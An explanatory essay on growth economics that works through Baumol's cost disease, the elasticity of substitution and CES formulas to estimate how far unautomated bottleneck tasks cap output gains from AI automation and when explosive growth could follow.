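# Bottleneck Sectors and Economic Take-off: How Far Unautomated Activities Limit Growth, and How to Test It

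## Sectors, tasks and substitution in models of economic growth

In the economics of growth, a bottleneck is an activity that limits total output because output depends on it and it improves slowly. The United States economy has grown at roughly 2 per cent a year for 150 years, as Jones (2026) notes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*. Some economists think that artificial intelligence (AI) able to do most human work could bring a take-off, in which growth rises from about 2–3 per cent a year to many times that rate. Others think that the activities that still need people will limit growth, even if machines do nearly everything else.

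Computers give some reason to think so. A person with a desktop computer now has 100 million times as many transistors as people had in the 1970s, yet nobody has become 100 million times more productive. Jones attributes the gap to the steps that computers did not automate. A computer can invert a matrix very quickly, but a person still decides which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test.

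### Baumol's two sectors

The argument is much older than the current interest in AI. Baumol (1967), in *Macroeconomics of Unbalanced Growth*, wanted to explain why American cities, universities and theatres kept running short of money. He sorted economic activities into two groups. In "progressive" activities, such as manufacturing, innovation and investment raise output per hour steadily. In the others, productivity rises only occasionally. He attributed the difference to the role of labour. People who buy an air conditioner do not know or care how many hours of labour went into it, but in teaching or live music those hours are more or less what the customer pays for. A half-hour horn quintet takes five players a total of two and a half hours of labour to perform, and critics and audiences would object to attempts to reduce that.

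Wages in the two groups are linked because workers can change jobs, so over the long run pay in the concert hall has to keep up with pay in the factory. Rising output per hour covers the higher wages in the factory but not in the concert hall, so the price of a concert rises without limit relative to the price of an air conditioner.

The effect on growth depends on how buyers respond. *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (Nordhaus, 2015) gives an example with two sectors: information, where productivity rises by 10 per cent a year, and handicrafts, where it does not rise at all. Suppose that people start by spending half their money on each. Total growth is the average of the two sectors' productivity growth rates, weighted by their shares of spending, so it starts at 5 per cent.

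From then on, growth depends on how people divide their spending between the two sectors. Information gets about 10 per cent cheaper each year relative to handicrafts, and people buy relatively more of it. If they buy only a little more, its share of spending falls, handicrafts come to dominate the budget, and growth drifts towards zero. If the extra quantity exactly offsets the lower price, the shares stay constant and growth stays at 5 per cent. If they buy enough more that information's share of spending rises, growth climbs towards 10 per cent. Economists call the slowing case the Baumol effect, or Baumol's cost disease; Nordhaus calls the opposite case "cost euphoria".

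### The elasticity of substitution

These cases differ in their elasticity of substitution, usually written σ (sigma), which John Hicks and Joan Robinson introduced independently in 1932 and 1933, according to HET Website's *The Elasticity of Substitution*. It is the percentage change in the ratio in which buyers use two things when their relative price changes by 1 per cent. If information becomes 1 per cent cheaper relative to handicrafts and σ is 0.5, people use about 0.5 per cent more of it relative to handicrafts, so they spend relatively less on it. Two things are complements if σ is below one, in which case the one that becomes cheaper loses share of spending, and substitutes if σ is above one, in which case it gains share.

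In their survey of growth models, *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, Trammell and Korinek (2020) give everyday examples of how substitutable goods are. Left and right shoes have an elasticity of substitution of zero. Food and other goods are complements, so people spent a larger share of their income on food when it was scarce. Factory goods and handmade goods are good substitutes, so people spent a growing share on factory goods as these became plentiful after the Industrial Revolution.

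Nordhaus shows how fast the shares move. The ratio of the two spending shares changes each year by (σ − 1) times the gap in productivity growth. Applied to the example, his formula gives these growth rates:

| σ between the two goods | Growth at the start | After 20 years | After 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 1.2% | 0.1% |
| 0.5 | 5% | 2.7% | 0.8% |
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 1.5 | 5% | 7.3% | 9.2% |

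The top row is Baumol's own result. He found that if a society keeps the two outputs in a fixed ratio, its growth rate is r/(1 + Ke^(rt)), where r is productivity growth in the progressive sector, t is time in years and K is the initial number of workers in the stagnant sector for each worker in the progressive one. The slowdown was therefore conditional on the fixed ratio. Baumol also treated the case of σ equal to one, in which the stagnant sector keeps its share of spending while its output shrinks relative to the other's. He thought that retailing and higher education were heading for the slowdown, and that stately houses and hand-worked furniture were going out of use.

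The table leaves out any effect of rising income on the shares of spending that go to each sector. Baumol thought there was such an effect, and that demand for higher education, for instance, rises strongly with income. If he was right, spending can shift towards slow sectors, and growth can slow, even where σ is not below one.

### The CES function

To build σ into a model, economists mostly use the constant-elasticity-of-substitution (CES) function. Kenneth Arrow, Hollis Chenery, Bagicha Minhas and Robert Solow introduced it in 1961, in a paper whose making Biddle (2020) traces in *The Origins of the CES Production Function*. With two inputs it reads:

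Y = [a₁X₁^ρ + a₂X₂^ρ]^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Y is total output, and X₁ and X₂ are the quantities of the two inputs. The weights a₁ and a₂ are positive numbers, here adding up to one, that express how much each input matters. The exponent ρ (rho) restates σ in a form convenient for algebra, and is negative for complements and positive for substitutes. At σ = 1, ρ is zero and the formula is undefined, but as σ approaches one, the formula approaches the simpler Cobb-Douglas function, Y = X₁^a₁ × X₂^a₂, in which each input keeps a fixed share of cost.

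With equal weights and one unit of each input, output is 1. If X₁ increases to 100 while X₂ stays at one, output rises to about 30 when σ is 2, to 10 when σ is 1, and to 1.98 when σ is 0.5. When σ is 0.5, no further increase in X₁ can raise output above 2.

Treating the elasticity of substitution, σ, as constant is a simplification. Trammell and Korinek point out that the true elasticity may vary with how plentiful each input is, and may change over time for other reasons. Every estimate of σ comes from an economy in which people do much of the work, so using one to forecast the effects of near-full automation (machines doing almost all tasks) means extrapolating far beyond the conditions in which it was measured.

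### Three elasticities under one letter

Economists use σ for at least three different elasticities of substitution, which causes much confusion. The first is between the goods consumers buy, such as medical care and electronics. The second is between tasks, the single steps of production that either people or machines can carry out. In a hospital, these include taking a history, reading a scan and turning a patient in bed. The third is between capital (machines, software, buildings) and labour across the whole economy. The same algebra describes all three, including consumer choice, since consumers in these models behave like factories that turn goods into satisfaction, as Trammell and Korinek remark. However, the value of σ may differ from one case to another.

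How much a stagnant sector holds back the economy depends on the elasticity of substitution between goods, as in Baumol's argument. Within a sector, the effect of a stagnant task depends on the elasticity between tasks. A hospital with free and instant scan-reading still needs someone at the bedside, so if the tasks are strong complements, its output rises little, regardless of what consumers would be willing to buy.

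The elasticity of substitution between capital and labour affects growth differently from the elasticity between goods, because firms can use output to make more capital. In the two-goods example with σ above one, growth levels off just below 10 per cent. When capital substitutes for labour, firms can turn extra output into machines that produce still more output, so growth need not level off. Nordhaus simulated an economy with a constant workforce, information capital whose productivity rises by 10 per cent a year, and an elasticity of 1.25 between the two. Growth kept rising and exceeded the range of his chart after about 70 years.

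Most estimates of σ in this literature concern capital and labour, but readers often take them for estimates about tasks. In the model of Jones and Tonetti (2026), *Past Automation and Future A.I*, a machine can completely replace a person within any given task, while the tasks themselves are complements. When wages rise relative to the cost of machines, firms automate the tasks where the choice between the two was already close. This makes it easier to replace labour with capital than if the division of tasks were fixed, so the elasticity between capital and labour is higher than the elasticity between tasks. A measured value of 0.5 for capital and labour therefore implies a value of at most 0.5 for tasks, and Jones and Tonetti settle on 0.3.

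Even if tasks are complements, capital can therefore become a substitute for labour if machines learn to do every task. In a revised version of their survey, Trammell and Korinek (2023) say that the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour is not above one today, and their central question is whether and when AI will change that.

### Shares, productivity, and level against growth

A cost share is the part of total spending or cost that goes to one task, sector or input, and it measures how much an improvement there is currently worth. In Nordhaus's example, computers took about 2 per cent of American consumer spending in 2000, and their relative price was falling by about 10 per cent a year. With an elasticity of substitution of 1.25 between computers and everything else, their share would reach 2.6 per cent after a decade, which is close to what happened. Yet growth in total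 consumption would rise only from 1.20 to 1.26 per cent a year, because computers, though a good substitute for other goods, would still make up a small share of spending.

Income shares also enter the standard measure of technical progress, growth in total factor productivity (TFP), which is the part of output growth that growth in the quantity of capital and labour does not explain. Suppose output and capital each grow by 3 per cent and hours worked by 1 per cent. If capital receives 35 per cent of income, its average share in American private business since 1950, it accounts for 1.05 percentage points of output growth and labour for 0.65, leaving TFP growth of 1.3 per cent. Jones and Tonetti divide TFP growth into three parts: the rate at which machines get better at their tasks times the capital share, the rate at which people get better at theirs times the labour share, and a residual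 from other sources.

A new technology can raise the level of output without permanently raising its growth rate. If it makes an economy twice as productive and then stops improving, output stays at twice what it would have been, but growth returns to its old rate once the change is complete. Aghion, Jones and Jones (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, show that whether automation raises only the level of output or also long-run growth can depend on σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks. They consider a one-off increase in the share of research tasks that machines perform. If research tasks are complements, the increase raises the level of output and, in the usual case where new ideas get harder to find, leaves long-run growth unchanged. If the elasticity between those tasks is one, the same increase raises growth permanently.

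A large change in the level of output can look just like a take-off while it is happening. A tenfold rise over eight years means growth of about 33 per cent a year, even if growth then returns to its ordinary rate.

Definitions of "explosive growth" differ. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, require world output in a year to exceed 130 per cent of its highest level in any earlier year, which excludes recoveries from disasters. At 30 per cent a year an economy doubles in under three years; at 2 per cent it needs 35. Nordhaus uses a threshold of 20 per cent when he tests for an approaching singularity. For Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, growth is explosive when it is faster than exponential, meaning that the growth rate keeps rising. Aghion and colleagues distinguish two forms of this.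 In a "Type I" explosion the growth rate rises without bound but is finite at every date. In a "Type II" explosion output becomes infinite by a particular date, which a physical economy could only approximate for a while. In what follows, explosive growth means growth whose rate keeps rising and reaches a threshold, usually 20 or 30 per cent a year. The threshold excludes cases such as an economy whose growth rate rises from 2.0 to 2.5 per cent over fifty years, which is not a take-off.

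### What the two camps claim

Those who think a fast take-off is plausible argue that investment can multiply AI workers but not people. More output then buys more AI workers, who produce more output and more ideas. Erdil and Besiroglu put the odds of widespread automation and explosive growth by the end of this century at about even. In a simple simulation by Davidson and colleagues, full automation of software research and 5 per cent automation elsewhere lead to a singularity within six years, and the result holds despite bottlenecks if tasks are automated fast enough.

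Charles Jones, Christopher Tonetti and others who stress bottlenecks reply that tasks are complements, so human work, which improves slowly, limits total output even after machines have taken over most tasks. Aghion and colleagues say the limit comes from "what is essential and yet hard to improve". Jones and Tonetti expect growth to speed up slowly and to explode only once machines have taken over all the "weak links", their term for bottlenecks.

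The camps share most of their equations but disagree about how long any essential activity will remain unautomated. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, raises a fair objection to the Jones and Tonetti model. The model assumes that new ideas improve all tasks together, whereas in practice the high price of a bottleneck would draw research towards removing it. Baumol's horn quintet seems a hard case because research cannot shorten the piece, but Baumol himself granted that the mass media had raised productivity spectacularly by creating close substitutes for live performance. Whether a recording removes the bottleneck depends on how many listeners will accept it in place of the concert, which in turn depends on σ.

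## How far output can rise when a few sectors are never automated

Suppose that machines become infinitely productive in most activities but never take over the rest. If σ is below one, total output rises to a finite ceiling. The height of that ceiling depends on σ, on the unautomated activities' share of total cost, and on whether displaced workers can move into those activities. In some cases, whether workers can move changes the ceiling twentyfold.

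### The ceiling when workers stay where they are

Jones and Tonetti derive the ceiling from the CES function. Let X₁ be the output of the automated activities and X₂ that of the resisting ones, and write the function as

Y^ρ = a₁X₁^ρ + a₂X₂^ρ

When σ is below one, ρ is negative, so X₁^ρ shrinks as X₁ grows. At σ = 0.5, for example, ρ is −1 and X₁^ρ is simply 1/X₁. If X₁ becomes infinite, the first term vanishes, leaving

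Y = a₂^(1/ρ) × X₂

Output is now proportional to X₂. The automated activities have become so plentiful that more of them adds nothing.

Nobody can observe the weight a₂, but cost shares can stand in for it. If markets are competitive, the resisting activities' share of cost before the change is a₂(X₂/Y)^ρ. Call this share 1 − s, so that s is the share of the activities that are about to become infinitely productive. Dividing new output by old output then gives

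new output / old output = (1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

When the cost share s is small, the proportional gain is roughly s × σ/(1 − σ), which equals s at σ = 0.5 and 3s at σ = 0.75.

Jones and Tonetti apply the formula to software, which accounts for about 2 per cent of American GDP. Infinitely productive software would raise output by 0.9 per cent if σ is 0.3, by 2 per cent if it is 0.5 and by 6 per cent if it is 0.75. Jones was using the middle case when he told a Stanford audience in May 2026 that infinite software would make Americans just 2 per cent richer.

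Their second example is all cognitive work, meaning anything a person could do remotely with a computer. Labour receives about two-thirds of GDP, and they assume half of this pays for cognitive tasks, so s is one-third. At σ = 0.3 output rises by about 19 per cent (Jones and Tonetti write 18). At 0.5 it rises by 50 per cent, and at 0.75 it more than triples.

According to Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026), Jones gives a similar figure in the published version of his essay, where GDP would rise by 19 per cent if AI replaced half of all inputs. The formula gives that result when σ is 0.2, the value that Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) attributes to the Jones and Tonetti model.

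These gains are small partly because the calculation holds everything else fixed. In the cognitive example, half of the wage bill had been going to people whose work is now free, and the formula leaves out anything they could produce in other jobs.

### When freed workers move

In the model of Aghion and colleagues, workers replaced by machines move to the remaining tasks. Automation spreads the same amount of capital over more tasks and concentrates the same number of workers on fewer.

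To see how this affects the ceiling, start with an economy in which people do everything, at a single wage, and machines then take over activities with cost share s. The whole workforce moves into the rest, so the number of workers there rises by a factor of 1/(1 − s). If s is 95 per cent, there are 20 times as many. Output at the ceiling is proportional to X₂, so the ceiling rises by the same factor:

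(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ)) × 1/(1 − s) = (1/(1 − s))^(1/(1 − σ))

The exponent has changed from σ/(1 − σ) to 1/(1 − σ), which makes a large difference when s is large:

| Cost share automated | σ = 0.3, workers stay | σ = 0.3, workers move | σ = 0.5, workers stay | σ = 0.5, workers move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.3-fold | 2.7-fold | 2-fold | 4-fold |
| 80% | 2.0-fold | 10-fold | 5-fold | 25-fold |
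| 95% | 3.6-fold | 72-fold | 20-fold | 400-fold |
| 99% | 7.2-fold | 720-fold | 100-fold | 10,000-fold |

Jones and Tonetti use both versions. For an economy in which 5 per cent of tasks are never automated, they give the gain as 20^(σ/(1 − σ)), or 3.6-fold at their preferred σ of 0.3. They assume here that every worker stays in place. In their historical accounting, labour instead concentrates on the remaining tasks, which makes the exponent 1/(1 − σ). The second version is more natural over several decades, because people who would have become accountants can train for something else.

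Whether workers can move also matters in Jones's illustration of a chain with 20 links. He says that making 17 of the links infinitely strong can have modest effects. If the links have equal cost shares and σ is 0.3, output rises 2.3-fold when workers stay where they are, which is fairly modest given infinite productivity in 85 per cent of the economy. Output rises 15-fold when workers move to the other three links.

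Worker movement matters less in the cognitive example, because s is smaller and a third of cost goes to capital. Suppose all the freed cognitive workers moved into the other half of human work, doubling the labour there, while the rest of the capital stock stayed the same. At σ = 0.3, output would rise by about 48 per cent, compared with 19 per cent without movement. At σ = 0.5, it would double.

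In *Consequences of automating remote work*, an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, Matthew Barnett also found that the economy doubled in his most conservative scenario, but it grew more than tenfold in the one he thought more likely. According to a reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Comment on Barnett (2025)*, he classed about 34 per cent of tasks as remote, and at σ = 0.5 his gain ranged from 1.5-fold to threefold, depending on how far workers moved. The lower figure matches the formula if workers don't move, since 1/(1 − 0.34) is about 1.5.

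### What the larger figures assume

The 72-fold and 400-fold gains apply to an economy in which wages are the only cost. If capital receives 35 per cent of income and already does part of the automated work, wages make up only 65 per cent of cost. The workforce of a never-automated sector with a 5 per cent share can then grow at most 13-fold, rather than 20-fold. The ceiling on output gains falls from 72-fold to 47-fold at σ = 0.3, and from 400-fold to 260-fold at σ = 0.5.

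They also assume that any worker can do any job. Programmers cannot become electricians within a month, and some never will. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) drops this assumption in its scenarios up to 2030, where workers displaced by AI have to search for jobs in other occupations. While they search or retrain, the economy is somewhere between the two columns of the table, probably nearer the one with the lower values at first.

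Even if workers can move freely into the activities that resist automation, they may add little output there. Jones and Tonetti expect people to go on doing activities such as rewiring old buildings, running kindergarten classes and playing professional sport for at least several decades. Twenty times as many electricians could rewire roughly 20 times as many buildings. But with 20 times as many kindergarten teachers, classes would be very small, which parents would value, though surely not 20 times as much. A sports league would still have only one champion, however many players it had. If a twentyfold increase in staff raised the output of the activities that resist automation only fivefold, the ceiling at σ = 0.3 would be 18-fold.

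Both formulas could also underestimate the ceiling, because they hold fixed what one worker can produce in an activity that resists automation. Coey points out that in the Jones and Tonetti model, a machine either replaces the worker in a task or does not help, whereas people often work with AI on the same task. If better tools made each electrician or nurse twice as productive, X₂ and the ceiling would both double.

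*Comment on Barnett (2025)* shows that holding σ constant through changes this large is riskier still. Barnett's optimistic case used an elasticity of 10 between remote and non-remote work, so a thousandfold increase in remote work raised output 300-fold. The reply splits the economy into two industries, accounting and bricklaying. Customers can switch easily between their products, but each industry needs both kinds of work in nearly fixed proportions. For a small change, the elasticity for the whole economy is still about 10, because customers buy more from the accountants, who use mostly remote work. As remote work becomes very cheap, both industries spend a growing share of their budgets on non-remote work, and the elasticity falls below one. In one version of this economy, with the same starting elasticity and cost share, output levels off at 2.3 times its initial level.

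Those numbers were chosen to make the point, and other choices gave a 50-fold rise. Still, the example shows that a high measured elasticity cannot rule out a low ceiling. σ can also rise over time, because buyers who face a very expensive bottleneck have a strong reason to look for substitutes.

### How a ceiling affects the speed of growth

Growth depends on how quickly output reaches its ceiling as well as how high the ceiling is. A 72-fold rise over 20 years means average growth of about 24 per cent a year, which is a take-off by any definition. Over 50 years it means 9 per cent a year, and over a century 4.4 per cent. With workers in place, the 3.6-fold rise means 6.6 per cent a year over 20 years. The 19 per cent gain from free cognitive work would add less than one percentage point a year over those 20 years, and a ceiling that low rules out a sustained take-off however fast automation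 proceeds.

Machines do not have to be infinitely productive for most of this to happen. Suppose that they make each worker in the automated activities m times as productive, and that workers go wherever the pay is best until wages are equal. Output then rises by a factor of

[s × m^(σ − 1) + (1 − s)]^(1/(σ − 1))

When s is 95 per cent and σ is 0.5, a hundredfold improvement in output per worker raises total output 48-fold. When σ is 0.3, the gain is 32-fold, nearly half of the ceiling.

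The next table shows the σ = 0.5 case over time. Output per worker rises by 30 per cent a year in the automated activities and stays constant in the others.

| Years | Output per worker, automated activities | Workers in resisting activities | Total output | Growth rate at that point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 5% | 1 | 29% |
| 18 | 100 | 34% | 48 | 20% |
| 26 | 1,000 | 62% | 156 | 11% |
| 35 | 10,000 | 84% | 282 | 5% |

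Growth in each row is roughly 30 per cent times the share of workers, and of spending, that is still in the automated activities, and the Baumol effect shrinks that share. Eventually nearly everyone works in the resisting activities, and total output can grow only as fast as output in those activities. Output then depends on the number of workers and on how quickly people get better at the work. Jones and Tonetti assume that people improve by 0.5 per cent a year, so output per person in their model eventually grows at about that rate if some tasks always need people. But the economy in the table spends a generation growing at rates that no country has sustained, and ends up almost 300 times as rich.

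The table uses the optimistic assumption that machines enter 95 per cent of the economy at the start. If automation spreads gradually, the gains come late. At σ = 0.3, making half of the economy infinitely productive raises output 2.7-fold if workers move to the other half. Going from 90 to 95 per cent raises it by the same factor, because that also halves the share left for people. This arithmetic underlies Jones's view that growth will speed up only after machines have taken over the vast majority of the weak links.

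So the ceiling alone does not show that growth will be slow. Conversable Economist expects modest effects for a decade or two, partly because of the 19 per cent figure and partly because it expects the changes to take a few decades. The 19 per cent figure depends on a low σ and on workers staying in place. The timing depends on how fast automation spreads, which a ceiling formula cannot determine.

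### What changes when σ is one or more

As σ approaches one, the exponents in both formulas grow without limit. At σ = 1, output follows the Cobb-Douglas function and has no ceiling, so an infinite X₁ makes output infinite for any s above zero. Jones and Tonetti take this as a reason to think σ must be below one, since infinite output from infinite software is hard to believe.

The contrast is less sharp when the improvement is finite. At σ = 1, making software a million times as productive would raise output by only 32 per cent, because software's share of cost is so small. In the cognitive example, if workers stay in place and cognitive work becomes a hundred times as productive, output rises 3.6-fold at σ = 0.9, 4.6-fold at σ = 1 and 5.8-fold at σ = 1.1, with no sudden jump at one. Even if workers stay in place, the ceiling for 95 per cent automation at σ = 0.9 is about 500 billion times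 current output, which is too high to matter in practice.

Over a long period, however, the difference is large, as Nordhaus's two-sector example showed, and it is even larger in research. Aghion and colleagues find that if the elasticity of substitution between research tasks is above one, growth becomes explosive under fairly general conditions, even without further automation, because firms can keep adding capital and no longer need researchers. They treat values below one as the natural case partly because such growth has not occurred.

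When the elasticity of substitution between tasks is exactly one, partial automation can be enough to make output infinite by a particular date. In one example from Aghion and colleagues, this happens when machines do half of the tasks in production and half of those in research, provided that new ideas raise production strongly enough and existing ideas make new ones easier to find. However, they also cite evidence that innovation may be getting harder.

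### Superintelligence and physical limits

Aghion and colleagues put the bottleneck argument in a form that does not depend on people at all. They give every task its own productivity, aᵢ, and suppose that a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any person, raises productivity to infinity in a share θ of tasks. Output then depends only on the other tasks:

Y = [∫ (aᵢXᵢ)^ρ di]^(1/ρ), taken over the tasks from θ to 1

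If the productivity of those tasks cannot rise much, output cannot become infinite by a certain date (a Type II explosion), and there may be little growth of any kind. This holds even if machines perform every task, because the productivity of an automated task can also be hard to raise.

Energy is one possible bottleneck. The fastest computer of 2016 performed about 10¹¹ times as many operations per second as the Colossus machine of 1943. Over roughly the same period, power plants became only modestly more efficient, and Carnot's theorem, which limits how much work an engine can extract from heat, leaves them little room to improve. Land is another candidate because, as Conversable Economist notes, AI will not create more of it.

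Intelligence might still overcome some of these limits. Aghion and colleagues consider an AI that improves itself until its productivity at cognitive tasks is unbounded. If physical tasks are essential, the direct effect on output may be modest. But the AI could also do research on physical tasks, and output would then explode if their productivity could keep rising without limit, but not if it has a fixed maximum. The model is compatible with either assumption, so choosing between them requires evidence from engineering and physics.

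Bayesian Investor expects robots to do general physical work about as well as people by around 2030. After that, he expects energy and similar inputs to be the bottlenecks, and he argues that σ will then no longer matter. That goes too far, because the ceiling formula doesn't depend on who or what performs the bottleneck activities. If energy is scarce and σ is low, energy limits output just as nurses would.

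X₂ could then grow much faster than the number of people does, because robots can build power stations and more output can pay for more robots. Even if power stations never became more efficient, their number could double every few years until fuel, land or waste heat set a limit, and the rest of the economy could grow just as fast.

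## Growth models in which automation keeps spreading

The ceiling on output is fixed only if machines never take over the activities that remain. If they keep taking over more of them, the ceiling rises. When workers can move freely, it is proportional to (1/h)^(1/(1 − σ)), where h is the share of tasks, weighted by their original cost, that people still do, and σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. Each halving of h raises the ceiling 2.7-fold at σ = 0.3 and fourfold at σ = 0.5. Its growth rate therefore depends on how long a halving takes:

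| Time for the human share of tasks to halve | Growth of the ceiling, σ = 0.3 | Growth of the ceiling, σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 40 years | 2.5% a year | 3.5% a year |
| 20 years | 5.1% | 7.2% |
| 10 years | 10% | 15% |
| 5 years | 22% | 32% |

A take-off is therefore possible even when tasks are strong complements and people always have something left to do. But if the halvings come at a steady pace, growth is fast, at a constant rate. Explosive growth requires halvings at ever shorter intervals. Machines must also become plentiful and productive enough to keep output near the ceiling.

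### Better machines against wider automation

Machines can get better at tasks they already do, and they can take over new ones. Benjamin Jones and Xiaojie Liu put both kinds of progress into a growth model in 2024. According to *Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026), they found that the two together can produce balanced growth, at a constant rate, if the things being combined are complements.

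The balance arises because the two kinds of progress push the capital share in opposite directions. In a CES economy where machines do a share γ of the tasks,

capital income / labour income = (γ/(1 − γ))^(1/σ) × (L/K)^((1 − σ)/σ)

Here K is the quantity of machines multiplied by their productivity, and L is the same for people. Suppose σ is 0.5, machines do half the tasks, and K equals L, so that capital and labour each receive half of income. If machines become ten times as productive, output rises to 1.8 times its original level, but the capital share falls from 50 to 9 per cent because machine work is now cheap and human work is scarce, which is the Baumol effect. If machines also come to do 76 per cent of the tasks, the capital share returns to 50 per cent and output is 4.3 times its original level.

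The capital share matters for growth because it measures how much output rises when the stock of machines grows by 1 per cent. If machines only get better at their existing tasks, the capital share falls, and growth that depends on building more machines fades. To keep the share constant, γ/(1 − γ) has to rise in proportion to (K/L)^(1 − σ). This balance between the spread of automation and the growth of capital per worker may explain why two centuries of automation have brought neither explosive growth nor a collapse of the labour share. The condition also shows how fast automation has to spread, which the claims about feedback loops below depend on.

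### When machines make machines

If machines can do every task, including building more machines, growth no longer depends on people. The simplest case in Trammell and Korinek is Y = AK + BL, where machines and people are perfect substitutes and A is the number of machines that one machine can build in a year. If A is one half, firms put 40 per cent of output into new machines, and 5 per cent of machines wear out each year, the stock of machines grows by 15 per cent a year, and output soon grows at the same rate.

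That is a take-off, but growth stays at 15 per cent. If research raises A by 2 per cent a year, growth reaches 25 per cent after 20 years and 35 per cent after 35 years, and continues to rise. An elasticity of substitution between capital and labour that stays above one, as in Nordhaus's simulation, is enough for this, even if substitution is imperfect.

Growth also depends on where machines replace people. Suppose they replace people in factories that make capital goods, such as robots and data centres, but remain complements to labour in consumer services. The stock of machines can then grow very quickly, while consumption growth is limited by how fast human work improves. If the elasticity of substitution between machines and labour in the consumer sector is instead exactly one, consumption grows at capital's share in that sector times the growth rate of the machine stock. With a share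 of one-third and machines growing by 15 per cent a year, consumption grows by 5 per cent a year. Trammell and Korinek set this middle case aside because it needs an elasticity of exactly one. The complementary case is harder to dismiss, since those who stress bottlenecks expect it in hospitals and schools.

Trammell and Korinek also show that machines able to do all work need not start out cheap for full automation to happen eventually. Suppose a robot that does one worker's job costs $10 million. No firm will buy it while an ordinary machine earns a better return. But with a given technology, as the economy accumulates ordinary equipment, wages rise and the return on further equipment falls. In their model, with a capital share of one-third, robots become profitable once equipment per worker reaches half the price of a robot. If equipment per worker is $250,000 and grows by 2 per cent a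 year, that takes about 150 years, or about 35 years if the robot costs $1 million. So if machines can do all work at some price, full automation eventually arrives without any breakthrough, though it may take a very long time.

Land and energy could still become bottlenecks. Trammell and Korinek doubt that this will happen soon, because natural resources receive less than 5 per cent of income and the share is not rising noticeably. They prefer to assume an elasticity of substitution of one between resources and other inputs. With a 5 per cent resource share, full automation then raises long-run growth more than tenfold, for example from 1.5 to 20 per cent a year, but growth does not keep accelerating. Humanity uses energy at less than one five-thousandth of the rate at which sunlight reaches the ground. If energy use grew in step with output at 20 per cent a year, it would match that rate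 in about 47 years, so a resource limit of this kind could allow a take-off to begin and later end it.

### The innovation network

In their working paper for the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), Davidson and colleagues ask whether growth could become explosive well before machines do everything. To answer this, they divide the economy into sectors, such as AI software and computer hardware, and connect them in an innovation network, where research and automation in one sector make research in others more productive. For example, better software makes AI systems more capable researchers that can design better chips, and with better chips, more of these systems can run on the same budget.

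This is the technological feedback loop. There is also an economic loop, in which higher output pays for more computing power and research, which raise output again. Both loops work against diminishing returns, the tendency of each advance to take more research than the last. Growth becomes explosive if the loops together are stronger than the drag from diminishing returns.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) builds on this model and explains how to measure a loop's strength. Each link's value is the percentage by which one quantity rises when the quantity before it rises by 1 per cent. Multiplying the values around a loop gives its strength. If the strengths of all the loops add up to more than one, each round of improvement leads to a larger one.

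An economy with a single research sector, simpler than that of Davidson and colleagues, shows how partial automation can be enough. Let α be the capital share, f the share of human tasks that machines take over in both production and research, and r the number of times productivity doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. If the elasticity between tasks is one, growth is explosive when

α + f(1 − α) + f × r > 1

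The first term is the loop from output to capital and back, which exists today. The second comes from AI workers in production, and the third from AI workers in research. Less automation is needed when returns to research are high. With a capital share of 35 per cent, f has to reach 66 per cent if r is one-third, 39 per cent if r is 1, and 12 per cent if r is 5.

*Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a summary for general readers by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, puts the threshold for explosive growth at 13 per cent of tasks if automation is equal in all sectors. They calculate this from the labour share, the automated share of tasks in each sector, and past estimates of diminishing returns. Returns have diminished much less in hardware than elsewhere, so automating a task in hardware research does about ten times as much to bring on explosive growth as automating one in the production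 of final goods. Automating 8 per cent of tasks doubles the long-run growth rate, and automating another 5 percentage points makes growth explosive. Just above the threshold, many decades may pass before output approaches infinity.

In their simulation of a singularity within six years, machines do only 5 per cent of tasks outside software research. This share is below the general threshold, but fully automating software research strengthens the technological feedback loop enough to compensate.

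### What "bottlenecks do not overturn it" assumes

Davidson and colleagues state in their summary that both the 13 per cent threshold and the six-year simulation leave out bottlenecks. Both results assume an elasticity of substitution of one between tasks, so more AI work can always make up for slow progress in human work. At that elasticity, AI workers' share of costs stays the same however many there are, so the feedback loops never weaken.

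If tasks are complements, the loops weaken. After a large increase in the number of AI workers, each additional one contributes less, and AI-driven growth tails off. Davidson and colleagues call this "endogenous dampening" and regard it as an important feature of the economics of AI. They find that growth can still be explosive if new tasks are automated fast enough to offset the dampening. This finding does not support the six-year date, which comes from the version without bottlenecks.

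The formula for the race gives a rough estimate of how fast automation must spread to keep the share of cost that goes to AI workers from falling. If the number of AI workers doubles every year, the human workforce stays the same, and machines already do most tasks, the human share of tasks has to shrink by about 29 per cent a year at σ = 0.5, and by 38 per cent at σ = 0.3. At 29 per cent a year, people would have one thirty-second of their original tasks left after a decade. In an explosion the number of AI workers grows faster and faster, so automation would have to speed up as well.

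The two camps disagree about whether automation can move at that pace. Davidson and colleagues show that bottlenecks need not prevent an explosion if automation spreads fast enough, which is a real advance on models with a fixed set of human tasks. But their result assumes rapid automation, and they list its pace among the factors that will decide whether an explosion happens.

### Automation that learns from the work itself

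Farboodi and colleagues try to explain how fast automation spreads. In their model, AI needs data specific to each task, and doing the task generates that data as a by-product. A machine's productivity at a task is proportional to the accumulated data raised to a power η, between zero and one. At η = 0.2, doubling the machine's productivity takes 32 times as much data. Firms automate a task once using machines is cheaper than paying people.

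Machines eventually take over every task in this model if σ is no greater than 1/η. Since 1/η is always above one, this condition holds whenever tasks are complements. If automation stopped while people still did some tasks, machines would keep improving at their own tasks, and human work would become ever more expensive relative to machine work because the tasks are complements. People would also keep producing data about the remaining tasks, so machines would get better at those. Eventually, machines would be cheaper than people for those tasks too.

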